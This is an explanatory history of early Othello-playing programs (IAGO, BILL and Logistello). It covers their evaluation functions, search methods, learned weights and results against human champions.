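The program then worked backwards from full edges, where every disc is stable, to edges with more and more empty squares. For each empty square, it placed a black disc, looked up the value of the new edge, and multiplied that value by the chance that Black could legally play there. The chance was 1 if the move flipped a disc along the edge. Other moves might still be legal if they flipped discs in the interior, which the table did not cover, so the program estimated their chance from the neighbouring discs, except that it gave corners a chance of 0. The edge's value was the best of these options, including the option of not playing on the edge. The program ran through the whole table five times.

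#### X-squares and the interior

A table of single edges does not cover X-squares, which lie off the edge. Forbidding all moves to them would have been a mistake. In the first game of the 1980 world championship final, for example, Cerf played the X-square g2 at move 45. His opponent took the corner at h1, and Cerf could then stabilise discs along the other three sides of the board.

IAGO therefore estimated what an X-square disc would cost. If the corner beside it was empty, IAGO worked out what the two adjoining edges would be worth after the opponent took that corner. If this was worse than the present value, it averaged the two values according to the chance, p, of losing the corner:

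Expected value = p × value after losing the corner + (1 − p) × present value

For most positions p was 1 − m/120, where m is the move number. It fell from 0.75 at move 30 to 0.6 at move 48 because an opponent has fewer ways to exploit the square as the board fills. Against The Moor, IAGO played on X-squares at moves 29, 34 and 38. It lost a corner each time but still won by 38 discs.

Internal stability counted for much less. IAGO started from the occupied corners and worked inwards, marking a disc as stable if, along each of the four lines through it, it touched the edge of the board or a stable disc of its own colour. This method missed many stable discs, and in one position from Santa Cruz it found only 4 of the 12 in the interior. Rosenbloom thought this made little difference in close games, which rarely had many stable interior discs before IAGO could solve the ending.

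#### Mobility

IAGO did not simply subtract one side's number of moves from the other's. If p is now the player's count and o the opponent's, the score for current mobility was

1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)

with any fraction dropped. Suppose for simplicity that p and o are plain numbers of legal moves. A player with 4 moves against 1 scores 3000/7, or 428. A player with 15 against 11 scores 4000/28, or 142. Subtraction would rank the second player higher, by 4 to 3, although an opponent with 11 moves is in no immediate trouble and an opponent with one has no choice at all. (IAGO's actual counts gave two points for a square that only one side could use and one point for a square open to both.)

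At move 30, the lead of 4 to 1 would add about 45,000 to the total value. Edges counted so heavily that an edge score of only 100 out of 1,000 would add about 50,000.

IAGO also measured potential mobility, an estimate of the moves each player would have later in the game. For each player, it counted the opponent's discs next to empty squares, the empty squares next to the opponent's discs, and the sum of the number of opposing discs touching each of those squares. It applied the same formula to the two players' totals for each count and added the three results. The measure seems to have worked as intended. When Rosenbloom plotted it for the second game of the 1980 final, a peak in potential mobility came before every lead in legal moves.

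Counting legal moves was the slowest part of IAGO's evaluation. It took 3.4 milliseconds per player, and everything else took 0.5, so a full evaluation would have taken 7.3 milliseconds. IAGO reduced the average to 3.95 milliseconds by counting one side's moves a ply earlier and reusing the result for all the positions below, and by stopping the count once the total could no longer affect the search.

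### How IAGO searched

IAGO searched every move to one ply, then started again and searched to two, then three, until its time for the move ran out. With this method, called iterative deepening, the search depth did not have to be fixed in advance. Repeating the shallow searches added little time, because each extra ply took much longer to search than the one before. The shallow searches also provided a good order in which to examine the moves next time, which alpha-beta search needs to be efficient. If time ran out partway through a search, IAGO could still play the best move found so far, because it always examined the best move from the previous search first.

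IAGO ordered moves in two ways. It kept the top three plies of the search tree in order from one search to the next. Below that, it used a table that listed the replies to every possible move and rated each one. A reply's rating rose a little whenever the reply was legal and a lot whenever it proved best or allowed the program to skip the remaining moves.

Rosenbloom tested how much this helped on six positions from the 1980 world championship. He kept zero, one or three plies of the tree and combined each setting with four ways of ordering the remaining moves. The first was the order in which the program generated them, left to right and top to bottom. The second put the most valuable squares first. The other two used moves that had worked well earlier in the search, grouped either by move number or by the move they answered. The figures are average branching factors, so lower is better.

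| Plies kept in order | As generated | By square value | By move number | By the move answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

IAGO used the combination at the bottom right of the table. Lowering the branching factor from 5.6 to 4.1 cuts a six-ply search from about 31,000 leaves to about 4,750. Perfect ordering would have lowered it only to 3.9 on these positions, which would have removed about a quarter of the remaining leaves. With only six positions, some of the smaller differences could be chance, including the one between the last two columns, but the advantage of learned orderings over fixed ones was statistically clear.

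In play, IAGO's branching factor fell from 9.9 to about 4.0. Its 10,000 leaves per move imply a slightly higher figure, 4.3, because that total includes the leaves of the shallower searches. Its average search depth of 6.3 plies was not exceptional. At Northwestern, the two worst programs searched seven or eight plies and the better ones only four or five, so in 1980 a good evaluation function was worth more than a few extra plies.

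From about move 48, with 13 moves left, IAGO could find the move that led to the best final score. From about move 46, it could find out whether it had a winning move, but not the largest margin it could win by. Finding a win is easier because the program can stop as soon as it finds one, whereas a program looking for the biggest win has to keep checking the alternatives. According to Rosenbloom, searching one ply deeper in the middle of the game took about as long as searching five plies deeper for the best score or seven plies deeper for a win.

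### The weaknesses Rosenbloom admitted

IAGO's edge table valued edge discs too highly. Ladendorf and Rosenbloom tried a table that valued them less, and IAGO played the edges better but became weaker overall. To flip a line of discs, a player needs a disc of its own at the far end. By overvaluing the edges, IAGO had accidentally been acquiring those discs, which its measure of potential mobility did not take into account.

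IAGO also treated the four edges as independent, apart from the correction for X-squares. Rosenbloom constructed a position in which White can take a corner but will almost certainly lose the other three sides by doing so. IAGO rates the position highly for White while the corner is available, but the rating drops sharply once White takes it. Rosenbloom called this one of the program's major remaining weaknesses.

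IAGO had no opening book, so it played the first moves with the same evaluation function as the middle game, and Rosenbloom could not tell how much this hurt. He had also meant the program to treat a corner as certainly lost if the opponent could capture it at once through an X-square, but by an oversight it never tested for this. In several games at Santa Cruz, IAGO nearly ran out of time, using 28 of its 30 minutes.

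In *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, Leouski (1995) accepts that IAGO was world class but lists four more general faults. It used few features, added them together as though they were independent, relied on weights that Rosenbloom set by hand, and used one evaluation function for the whole game. The last criticism is only partly fair, since two of the four weights rose as the game went on. The third fault is fundamental to the design, because Rosenbloom could try only a limited number of weights and had no way to tell how far the winning set was from the best one.

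IAGO's most damaging weakness in play was that it counted a move that gave away a corner as equal to a good one. In its game against Aldaron, a program by Charles Heath, IAGO had eleven legal moves at move 42, and seven of them lost a corner immediately. Its evaluation had been favourable through move 40 but then fell sharply. Until then, IAGO had seemed to have plenty of mobility, and its search had not reached the point where the safe moves ran out.

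### The Santa Cruz Open, January 1981

Aldaron had a certain 34–30 win in that game until move 59, the second-last, when it chose the wrong square and lost by the same score. Neither Rosenbloom nor anyone else explained how a program could get such a simple position wrong. It was Aldaron's only defeat of the tournament, and Rosenbloom conceded that in one sense IAGO had won "by a fluke". If Aldaron, which ran on a TRS-80 home computer, had chosen the right square and the other results had stayed the same, it would have finished 8–0 and IAGO 7–1.

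The tournament took place on 17 and 18 January at the University of California and drew twenty entries, more than any computer chess event had. Rosenbloom followed it from Pittsburgh while his sister Kate operated a terminal in Santa Cruz. One of IAGO's wins was lucky, but the rest of its record was much more convincing. It beat each of the next four finishers and seven of the next nine. It also won two unofficial games, 40–24 in a rematch with Aldaron and 37–27 against Reversi Challenger, a program by Dan and Kathe Spracklen that it had already beaten 60–3. Its average score over all ten games was about 44–20. IAGO was among the best programs in the world, and probably the best.

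It is unclear how strong IAGO was by human standards. The programs had improved quickly since Northwestern, where IAGO had finished third among the machines, behind the Spracklens' program and Peter Frey's but ahead of The Moor. Frey, who organised both events, wrote in BYTE that any of the top eight programs at Santa Cruz could probably beat the best one from Northwestern, but his comparison did not include human players. The last two people to play IAGO in a tournament had both beaten it, and nobody measured how much it had gained on human players since then.

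The only direct evidence from Santa Cruz on how the programs compared with human players is Cerf's verdict on the top ones. He was better placed to judge than an ordinary spectator because he directed the tournament and, according to Frey, had been practising against several of the programs. Cerf felt that this had noticeably improved his endgame. Frey does not say which programs Cerf played or how often he won.

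### IAGO and the 1980 world championship final

Rosenbloom tested IAGO on the two games of the October 1980 final, in which Cerf beat Takuya Mimura of Japan 44–20 and 43–21. He gave the program each position in turn, with the time it would have had in a tournament, and compared its move with the player's.

| Game and player | Agreed with IAGO, up to move 45 | Equalled IAGO's solved choice, moves 46–60 | Average discs lost per move, moves 46–60 |
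|---|---|---|---|
| First game, Cerf | 52% | 88% | 0.7 |
| First game, Mimura | 55% | 86% | 4.0 |
| Second game, Cerf | 50% | 88% | 0.5 |
| Second game, Mimura | 43% | 86% | 1.4 |
| Both games | 50% | 87% | 1.6 |

The figures for moves 46 to 60 are the most reliable, because IAGO had solved those positions and its choices were the best available. They measure how accurately the two finalists played rather than IAGO's strength. The finalists matched IAGO's choice on 87 per cent of 30 moves, or 26, so they made four mistakes between them, apparently one each in each game. Mimura's mistake in the first game was to play b2 at move 46, when g7 would have limited his defeat to 2 discs instead of 24.

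A program that never makes such mistakes has an advantage over people who do, but only if it can still win at move 46. Perfect play from that move would not have won Mimura either game. He was already losing the first by 2 discs, and he lost the second by 22, of which his late mistake accounted for about 10.

Up to move 45, IAGO relied on its evaluation function alone, and the 50 per cent agreement for these moves is difficult to interpret. It compares well with the 38 per cent that Arthur Samuel reported for his checkers program against expert moves, but nobody knew how often two Othello experts would agree with each other. Rosenbloom also pointed out that if IAGO was better than the experts, a high level of agreement would be to their credit rather than the program's. A program could disagree with Mimura half the time whether it was better or worse than him.

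Agreement with IAGO was also a poor guide to who won. Over the whole first game, Cerf and Mimura each matched IAGO on 62 per cent of their moves, yet Cerf won by 24 discs. Rosenbloom attributed most of that margin to the single mistake at move 46, which hardly affects the percentage.

He then used IAGO's evaluation function to measure how much worse the players' moves were than the program's. In both games, Cerf's moves scored closer to IAGO's than Mimura's did. Cerf won both games, so this result would be expected if the evaluation function tracked good play. But IAGO's preferred move nearly always had the higher value by definition, so the comparison could not reveal positions where Cerf's judgment was better than the program's.

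IAGO misjudged at least two of Cerf's moves, 39 and 41 of the first game, so badly that Rosenbloom left them out of the percentage of agreement. At move 39 Cerf played h2, which allowed Mimura to take the corner at h1. IAGO evaluated the top and right edges separately. Its evaluation accounted for White being able to stay out of the corner for the moment, but not for White eventually having to play there and ruin the top edge. Leaving out two moves barely changes the percentage, but the world champion played them in a game he won, and they exposed the weakness that Rosenbloom had identified in his constructed position. They count against IAGO being Cerf's equal in the middle game.

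One of Rosenbloom's checks supported IAGO's evaluation. Before move 39 of the second game, IAGO rated Mimura's position as only slightly worse than even, although he went on to lose by 22. Rosenbloom had IAGO play both sides from there at two minutes a move, and Mimura's colour won 34–30. This suggests that Mimura still had a playable game and lost it afterwards, but it doesn't prove it, because IAGO chose the moves for both sides and any error in its evaluation would have affected both.

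Two games are also a small sample of championship play, and Cerf said in his 2025 interview with the World Othello Federation that neither showed Mimura at his best. He recalled being fairly sure that Mimura had a winning position in the middle of the first game and either missed the win or expected Cerf to make a mistake. Cerf thought Mimura was then too shaken to play his best in the second. Mimura was very young, and a Japanese television crew had come to London to film his expected victory. The World Othello Federation's results show that Mimura had beaten Cerf 43–21 earlier in the same championship, in a game that Rosenbloom did not analyse.

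A match would have been a far better test, and Rosenbloom tried to arrange one. Cerf replied in print that his schedule was very full and he was going to "see to it that it remains that way". The joke suggests that he doubted he would win, which fits his opinion of the programs, but it could equally reflect his regret at having already lost to a computer in public. His later win over Odin, a product for home computers, is weak evidence of how he would have done against IAGO.

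The claim in the title of Rosenbloom's report rests mainly on the opinion of Cerf, the reigning champion, supported by IAGO's perfect endgames and its results against other programs. This makes it reasonable to think that IAGO could have given Cerf a close match in 1981, but it is weaker evidence that IAGO could have competed with the best players in Japan. Cerf told the World Othello Federation that he never felt he was a great player and that he thought Mimura knew much more about the game. Each country could send only one player to the championship, so a program as strong as the champion might still have been weaker than many people who had no chance to compete for the title.

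## BILL: precomputed tables and weights learned from games

Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan wrote BILL at Carnegie Mellon, where Rosenbloom had written IAGO. They first described it in a 1986 report, *BILL: a table-based, knowledge-intensive othello program*, and had reached version 3.0 by 1990. BILL looked up much of its knowledge of the game in tables computed in advance. Lee and Mahajan calculated its weights from the results of thousands of games, whereas Rosenbloom had chosen IAGO's from his own opinions and a few trials.

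Lee was also working on a doctoral thesis about speech recognition, which he finished in 1988. A speech recogniser takes measurements of a sound and decides which word the speaker probably said. Lee and Mahajan treated Othello similarly, taking measurements of a position and deciding whether it probably belonged with the wins or the losses. The Chess Programming Wiki lists a 1986 report by Lee alone on this method, so the idea is about as old as the program.

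Others had already fitted an evaluation function for Othello to the results of games. In a 1984 master's thesis at Northwestern, Frey's university, Donald Mitchell labelled positions with the final margin in discs and used linear regression to find the combination of features that best predicted it. BILL was also a top program, and Scott's web page *the strong learning othello programs* lists it as "the first one".

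### How BILL addressed IAGO's limits

According to Leouski, BILL addressed all four general faults he found in IAGO. It had slightly more features, its formula allowed for overlap between them, and it learned their weights from games. It also had 24 evaluation functions, one for each move from the 25th to the 48th. Rosenbloom had made IAGO's edge weight rise in a straight line, but BILL's weights could rise or fall from one move to the next, depending on the games it learned from.

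A program evaluates the positions at the end of its search, so the 24 functions covered more of the game than the moves they were numbered for. A program that looks eight plies ahead would start using the function for move 25 at about move 17. By move 48 BILL could usually solve the rest of the game, so it no longer needed an estimate.

Leouski's own experiment supports dividing the game into stages. He trained a neural network, a formula with 313 adjustable numbers, to evaluate positions. After every ten training games he tested it against Wystan, a program by Jeff Clouse that used features such as mobility and stability. Each test had 60 games, one from each position that can arise after four moves, with rotations and reflections counted as the same position. With a single network for the whole game, the score could change by ten wins or more from one test to the next, and the average stopped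 improving after about 3,500 training games.

Leouski then trained three networks, for the opening, middle and end of the game, and blended their outputs according to the number of discs on the board. The results became steadier and much better, with a best score of 54 wins in 60 games. That score overstates the networks' strength because it is the highest of many tests. Wystan's strength against people is also unknown. Still, the improvement makes sense because a lead in discs means little at move 25 but decides the game at move 60.

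### How the tables worked

IAGO had a table for edges but none for legal moves, and it spent most of its evaluation time counting them. BILL relied much more heavily on tables, which, according to Leouski, allowed it to recognise hundreds of thousands of patterns in constant time. A constant-time lookup takes equally long whatever the pattern, and however much work went into calculating its value beforehand.

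To look up a line of squares, a program first turns it into a number. It can count an empty square as 0, a black disc as 1 and a white disc as 2, then multiply these values by 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on along the line and add the results. If the top edge has only a black disc on a1 and a white disc on b1, its number is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, so the program reads entry 7 of the table.

A move changes only a few squares, so the program can keep every line's number up to date with a few additions instead of recalculating it from scratch. If Black plays c1 and flips b1, the new disc adds 9 and the flipped disc subtracts 3, so the edge becomes number 13.

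Mobility suits this method because a move is legal only if it captures along some line, and a program can check each line separately. For every arrangement of discs on a line, a table can store the squares where Black could capture along it and the squares where White could. The board has 38 lines long enough for a capture: eight rows, eight columns and 22 diagonals of at least three squares. Separate tables for these lines would cover 131,166 arrangements in total, so two or three sets of tables would account for the hundreds of thousands of patterns. A program then needs 38 lookups instead of a search in up to eight directions from every empty square. When a disc on one square would capture along two lines, the program has to avoid counting that square twice or accept an approximate count.

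Programmers usually have to choose between a fast evaluation and a well-informed one. Precomputed tables ease this trade-off because the slow calculations happen before the game, but they are practical only for small groups of squares. An edge has 6,561 possible arrangements, and adding the two X-squares beside it raises the number to 59,049. A table for the whole board would need about 3 × 10³⁰ entries. BILL therefore still had to combine many partial evaluations into one estimate, and it used learning to do this.

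### Search and timing

Souris lists iterative deepening, killer tables, hash tables and zero-window search among BILL's methods. IAGO already used iterative deepening. A killer table stores moves that have recently refuted others so that the program can try them first. IAGO's table of good replies served much the same purpose.

A hash table stores positions that the program has already searched, along with the results. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, and the program can then reuse the stored result instead of searching the position again.

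Zero-window search saves work on moves that are probably not the best. Suppose the program has searched one move fully and found that it is worth +4. For the next move, it checks only whether the value is higher than +4. This takes less searching because the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear. If the value is not higher, the program goes on to the next move. If it is higher, the program has to search the move again to find its value, so the method saves work only when the program usually examines the best move first.

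A timing algorithm controls how long the program spends on each move and whether it starts a deeper search. If each extra ply takes four times as long as the one before, the next search will take about three times as long as all the searches so far. A program that has used more than a quarter of its time for the move will probably not finish that search, and may do better to save the remaining time for a harder position later.

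BILL searched an average of eight plies deep in the middle of the game, compared with 6.3 for IAGO. At IAGO's branching factor of about four, searching 1.7 plies deeper means examining roughly ten times as many positions. Faster computers must account for some of this increase, and the tables and search methods for the rest.

BILL's endgame seems to have improved much less over IAGO's. Souris writes that BILL could usually search to the end of the game with 13 to 15 squares empty. IAGO had already managed 13 to 15, depending on whether it looked for the best score or just a win. If BILL was much stronger than IAGO, the difference must have come mostly from the midgame, where BILL searched deeper and evaluated positions differently.

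### Learning from wins and losses

BILL's learning method, which Lee and Mahajan called Bayesian learning, has five steps:

1. Collect positions from many games, all at the same move number. Lee and Mahajan used 3,000 games that an earlier version of BILL had produced.
2. Label each position as a win or a loss for the player to move, according to how the game ended.
3. Measure the features of every position. Work out each feature's average among the wins and among the losses, how widely it varies in each group, and how the features vary together.
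4. Assume that the features in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. Given a new position, calculate how likely its features would be among the wins and among the losses, and use Bayes' theorem to turn the comparison into a probability of winning.

The comparison in the last step gives a number f, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

f = ln [p(x | win) × P(win)] − ln [p(x | loss) × P(loss)]

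Here x stands for the position's features, and p(x | win) is the height of the bell curve for wins at that point. P(win) and P(loss) are the shares of wins and losses among the training positions. The probability of winning is then

P(win | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A single feature is enough to show how this works. Suppose the feature averages +1 in positions that led to wins and −1 in positions that led to losses, with a variance of 4 in both groups, and that wins and losses are equally common. The height of each bell curve depends on the squared distance from its average, so

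f = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 4) = x / 2

At x = 2, f is 1 and the probability of winning is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

| Feature score, x | f | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.95 |

In this example the squares cancel out and f is a straight line. They do not cancel if the feature varies more among losses than among wins, or if two features are related differently in the two groups. In that case f contains squares of the features and products of pairs of features. Statisticians call such a formula a quadratic discriminant. For several features at once it is

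f = ½ (x − μ_L)ᵀ Σ_L⁻¹ (x − μ_L) − ½ (x − μ_W)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (x − μ_W) + ½ ln(|Σ_L| / |Σ_W|) + ln(P(win) / P(loss))

The subscripts W and L stand for wins and losses. Each μ is a list of the features' averages, and each Σ is a table showing how much each feature varies and how closely the features vary together.

The method needs few examples because it estimates few numbers. With four features, as in IAGO, wins and losses each require four averages, four variances and six covariances, which measure how pairs of features vary together. That makes 28 numbers in total. Each game supplies one position for each move number, so 3,000 games provide about 3,000 examples for estimating the 28 numbers at each move.

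### What BILL gained over weights set by hand

In *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988), Lee and Mahajan claim that their method combines the features automatically and in the best possible way, shows how they are correlated, can recover from a faulty feature, and directly estimates the probability of winning.

Correlation matters because two features may measure partly the same thing, as current and potential mobility do. Suppose two features each behave like the one in the table, and both have a score of 2. If they are independent, f is 2 and the probability of winning is 0.88. If their correlation is 0.8, f is only 1.11 and the probability is 0.75, barely more than one feature alone would give. A programmer who sets weights by hand can only guess how much to allow for this overlap.

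The method recovers from a faulty feature because it doesn't assume which features are good. If a feature has the same distribution in wins and losses, and is unrelated to the others, it drops out of the formula. If a programmer wrongly believes that a high score is good when it is bad, the averages are reversed and f becomes −x / 2. The program then avoids high scores, whereas IAGO would have kept seeking them until Rosenbloom noticed the problem.

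BILL's 24 functions all estimate the probability of winning. A value of 0.73 therefore means the same thing at move 25 and at move 48, so the program can compare lines that end at different points in the game. BILL's labels, unlike Mitchell's, also counted a win by 2 discs the same as a win by 40, so the program maximizes its estimated chance of winning rather than its margin.

The method combines features in the best possible way only if they follow normal distributions. Suppose that wins have an average of 1 and a variance of 4, as before, but losses are more spread out, with an average of −1 and a variance of 9. The estimated probability of winning is 0.69 at x = 2. It hardly rises after that, then falls to 0.5 at about x = 6 and below 0.05 at x = 10. The formula treats very high values of x as signs of a loss because the wider bell curve is higher at both extremes. It would therefore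 rate a position with a huge lead in mobility as almost certainly lost. Such positions may be rare in the training games, but a search examines thousands of positions that no sensible player would reach.

A quadratic formula also covers only pairs of features. It can give mobility more weight when a player's edges are weak, but it can't limit that extra weight to positions where an X-square is also occupied. Leouski notes that Lee and Mahajan left open whether more complicated relationships like this existed.

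Another weakness is that the method depends on the quality of the games. If the earlier BILL reached a winning position at move 30 but lost through later mistakes, the position went into the database as a loss. Labels for later positions should be more accurate, since fewer moves remained and the program could probably play the last dozen or so perfectly. *A genetic algorithm to improve an Othello program*, a 1995 paper by Jean-Marc Alliot and Nicolas Durand, criticises methods like BILL's for needing large databases of games. Because BILL produced its own games, building the database mainly took computer time. At an hour a game, 3,000 games would take one machine 125 days, so it was very tempting to play them quickly and accept some bad moves.

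Because BILL learned from its own games, it also did not need records of expert play. People still chose the features, but the weights did not depend on what champions thought mattered. If the champions misunderstood the game, BILL could learn better weights than they would have recommended.

BILL differed from IAGO in too many ways for its success to show that a nonlinear evaluation function is better than a linear one, though Lee and Mahajan took it as evidence of this. BILL also learned its weights, had a separate function for each move, searched deeper and used slightly different features. The fairest test would compare two versions of one program, on the same computer, that differ only in how they combine the features. Buro later found that a plain weighted sum fitted to game results by logistic regression did better than the quadratic method, so learning the weights probably helped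 BILL more than including squares and products of features did.

### BILL against other programs and people

Leouski writes that BILL surpassed IAGO completely, but he gives no scores or time limits. The claim is still believable, because searching an average of 1.7 plies deeper is a large advantage between programs of similar quality, and BILL's evaluation function was probably better too.

BILL's standing among the other programs of the late 1980s is less clear. It won the American championship for programs in 1989. In the same year, programs from at least seven countries met in London, where Polygon, by Alex Selby of Britain, won with 26 points out of 28, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *1st Computer Olympiad*. François Aguillon's Comp'Oth came second with 23. BILL was not among the leaders, presumably because Lee and Mahajan did not enter it, so the result doesn't show whether BILL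 or Polygon was stronger.

The London results also show that learning did not guarantee success. Greg Gupton, who published a paper that year on using a genetic algorithm to learn Othello, entered a program called Iago, which scored 7 points. It is unclear whether it was related to Rosenbloom's Iago. If Gupton's program used his learning method, the method did not make up for the program's other weaknesses.

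The best programs were well ahead of the rest in 1986 too. In a Usenet discussion that December, *Othello Game in C with Lookahead*, one contributor wrote that the extremely good players he knew could beat "all but the best 3 or 4 programs in the world". He considered himself well below the average tournament player, but he had beaten several programs that had good edge tables and some understanding of mobility. He also recommended Lee and Mahajan's report on BILL. His comments are only one person's impression, but they suggest that most programs still could not compete with a serious player and that a few were difficult even for experts. He does not say whether those few could beat a world champion.

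BILL's best-known result against a person is its win over Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player. Souris gives the score as 56–8, which must be the disc count from a single game because it adds up to 64. The game probably took place by 1990, since Souris, writing in about 1992, cites Lee and Mahajan's 1990 paper, *The Development of a World Class Othello Program*, as his reference for BILL 3.0. He does not give the exact date or the time limit, or say whether they played other games. A fast casual game would be much weaker evidence of BILL's strength than a tournament game.

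Rose was a strong opponent who had also written a program, Jonathan, which finished fourth in London with 18½ points. Unfamiliarity with how programs play is therefore unlikely to explain his loss.

The size of the win is weaker evidence of BILL's strength than it seems. On the American rating scale, a 48-disc margin would suggest that BILL was 480 points better than Rose. By the same reasoning, Rose's 64–0 win over Maruoka in 1981 would have made Rose 640 points better than Maruoka, who was that year's champion.

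BILL's win against Rose is some evidence that it was the better player. Suppose that before the game, BILL seemed equally likely to have a three-quarters chance of beating Rose or a one-quarter chance. After one win, the first possibility is three times as likely as the second. The evidence is weaker if people were more likely to report a win by BILL than a loss. Even if BILL was better than Rose, it might still have been weaker than the world champion, particularly while Japan had many of the strongest players.

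There is also an indirect argument that programs overtook the best human players in the 1980s. If Cerf was right that the best programs of 1981 were about equal to the best people, and BILL was much better than IAGO, then BILL should have been better than any champion of 1981. The weak point is Cerf's judgement. If he overrated IAGO, BILL may only have matched those champions. The champions of 1990 may also have been better than those of 1981.

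Given BILL's deeper search, learned evaluation and win over a leading player, it is more likely than not that programs had overtaken the best human players by 1990. This is not certain, because no world champion is known to have played BILL. Even Souris, who knew about the game against Rose, was not sure that programs had caught up.

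## Logistello: evaluation, search and openings learned from data

Lee and Mahajan designed a few features for BILL and used learning to set their weights. Michael Buro used learning much more widely in Logistello. He drew on thousands of earlier games and searches to estimate the value of small arrangements of discs, decide which lines of play the search could drop, and choose openings.

In *LOGISTELLO*, Buro (2002) dates his first experiments to 1991. The work became his doctoral thesis at the University of Paderborn in Germany, and he improved the program considerably after moving to the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. Logistello won its first tournament in October 1993. The version that played Murakami in August 1997 had a new evaluation function, a more selective search and a recalculated opening book.

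### Valuing a position by its parts

By 1997 Logistello covered the board with 46 overlapping groups of squares, which Buro called patterns, and looked up a value for the discs on each one. It had no separate formulas for mobility, edges or stable discs.

| Pattern | Places on the board | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonals of 4, 5, 6 and 7 squares | 4 of each length | 81, 243, 729 and 2,187 |
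| Diagonals of 8 squares | 2 | 6,561 |
| Rows 2 to 7 and columns b to g | 12 | 6,561 |
| An edge with its two X-squares | 4 | 59,049 |
| A 2×5 block in a corner | 8 | 59,049 |
| A 3×3 block in a corner | 4 | 19,683 |

Mark Brockington, who wrote the rival program Keyano, saw these patterns as a generalisation of BILL's tables for single lines. According to his paper *Keyano Unplugged* (1997), Buro extended the idea to regions of any shape and kept those that best separated won positions from lost ones.

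Logistello turned each pattern into a table index in the same way as BILL, except that white counted as 0, an empty square as 1 and black as 2. Suppose Black has played on the X-square b2 while the corner at a1 is still empty. If the program numbers the squares of the 3×3 block row by row, the calculation might look like this:

| Square | a1 | b1 | c1 | a2 | b2 | c2 | a3 | b3 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
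| Contents | empty | empty | empty | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| Code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Product | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 162 | 0 | 729 | 0 | 13,122 |

The products add up to 14,053, so the program reads that entry of the table. The value there might be −2.5 discs, because Black risks losing the corner. If Black also held a1, the index would be 14,054, and that entry might be +1.2. The table can make this distinction because it stores a separate value for every arrangement, whereas a single weight for discs on X-squares could not.

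The program then added the values from all 46 places and a small adjustment for parity, which depended on whether the number of empty squares was odd or even. With invented values, the whole calculation for Black might be:

| Part of the evaluation | Sum of the table values, in discs |
|---|---|
| Four 3×3 corners (−2.5, +0.3, +1.2, +0.3) | −0.7 |
| Four edges with X-squares | −0.3 |
| Eight 2×5 corners | +0.6 |
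| Twelve rows and columns | +2.1 |
| Eighteen diagonals | +0.9 |
| Parity | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.2 |

The program would expect Black to win by about two discs. The rows, columns and diagonals mostly measure mobility, as BILL's line tables did.

Logistello divided the game into 13 stages of four discs each and had a separate set of tables for each stage. Mirror images of an arrangement shared one value, which left about 114,000 different entries per stage, or nearly 1.5 million in all. Buro gives about 1.2 million for the version that played Murakami, probably because he left out arrangements too rare to value reliably.

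These tables held most of the program's knowledge of Othello. When Buro released the source code in 2002, he left out the tables, the training positions and the opening book. Anyone could compile the program, but it could not play until they had recreated the tables.

### The general model behind the patterns

Buro called his method GLEM, short for generalized linear evaluation model. It gives a position p the value

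e(p) = g(w₁c₁(p) + w₂c₂(p) + … + wₙcₙ(p))

Each c stands for a combination of simple facts, such as "a1 is empty and b2 is black". It equals 1 if all the facts are true and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. The function g can turn the sum into a probability of winning. Because g always rises with the sum, it never changes which of two positions scores higher, so the program can leave it out during the search.

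Buro (2002), in *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model*, uses chess to explain why combinations matter. A black king on its back rank indicates little about who will win, and a white rook on the seventh rank indicates somewhat more, but the two together are a much better sign for White than either alone. A plain weighted sum of the two would miss this, whereas GLEM can give the combination its own weight.

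In GLEM, the programmer supplies simple facts about a position and the computer finds which combinations matter. For Othello, the contents of the squares were enough. Buro thought chess would need more complex starting facts, such as which piece attacks which, because describing an attack square by square takes too many conditions.

With so many weights, overfitting is a serious risk. If an arrangement appears in only two training positions and Black happened to win both by 40 discs, its weight will be far too high. In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions*, Buro suggests fitting a weight normally if its arrangement appears about 20 times or more at a given stage, and setting it to zero if the arrangement appears four times or fewer. For counts in between, the programmer can pool examples from neighbouring stages.

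Zero is a safe value for an arrangement that hardly ever occurs, but Brockington pointed out that a rare arrangement may decide an important game. For Keyano, he trained neural networks on the common arrangements and used them to estimate the values of the rare ones. Buro addressed the same problem in July 1997, a month before the match, by generating positions to fill gaps in the tables.

GLEM also cannot represent an interaction between squares that never appear together in one pattern, however much data it has, because it only adds up the values of its patterns. In 1998 Buro tried adding patterns of 16 squares. The best version scored 55.8 per cent over 434 games against the program without them, although it searched 11 per cent fewer positions in the same time. A version with three kinds of large pattern instead of one scored only 54.3 per cent, because the extra knowledge did not make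 up for the further loss of speed.

Later programmers have found Logistello's design hard to improve on. In *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, an account of a current Othello program, Yamana writes that Edax, another strong program, uses Logistello's method "with almost no change". Yamana also trained a small neural network of a type that has succeeded in chess and shogi. Its estimates of the final margin were off by about 5.4 discs on average, compared with 3.5 for patterns. He regards this as a first attempt, and a larger network might do better.

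### Games to learn from

Learning requires positions whose outcomes are known. Games between experts provide them, but these games can make corners look less valuable than they are. Strong players rarely give up a corner without getting something in return, so in their games the side with more corners has usually conceded something else. A program that learned only from such games would give corners too little weight and misjudge the many positions in its search where a player had lost a corner by mistake.

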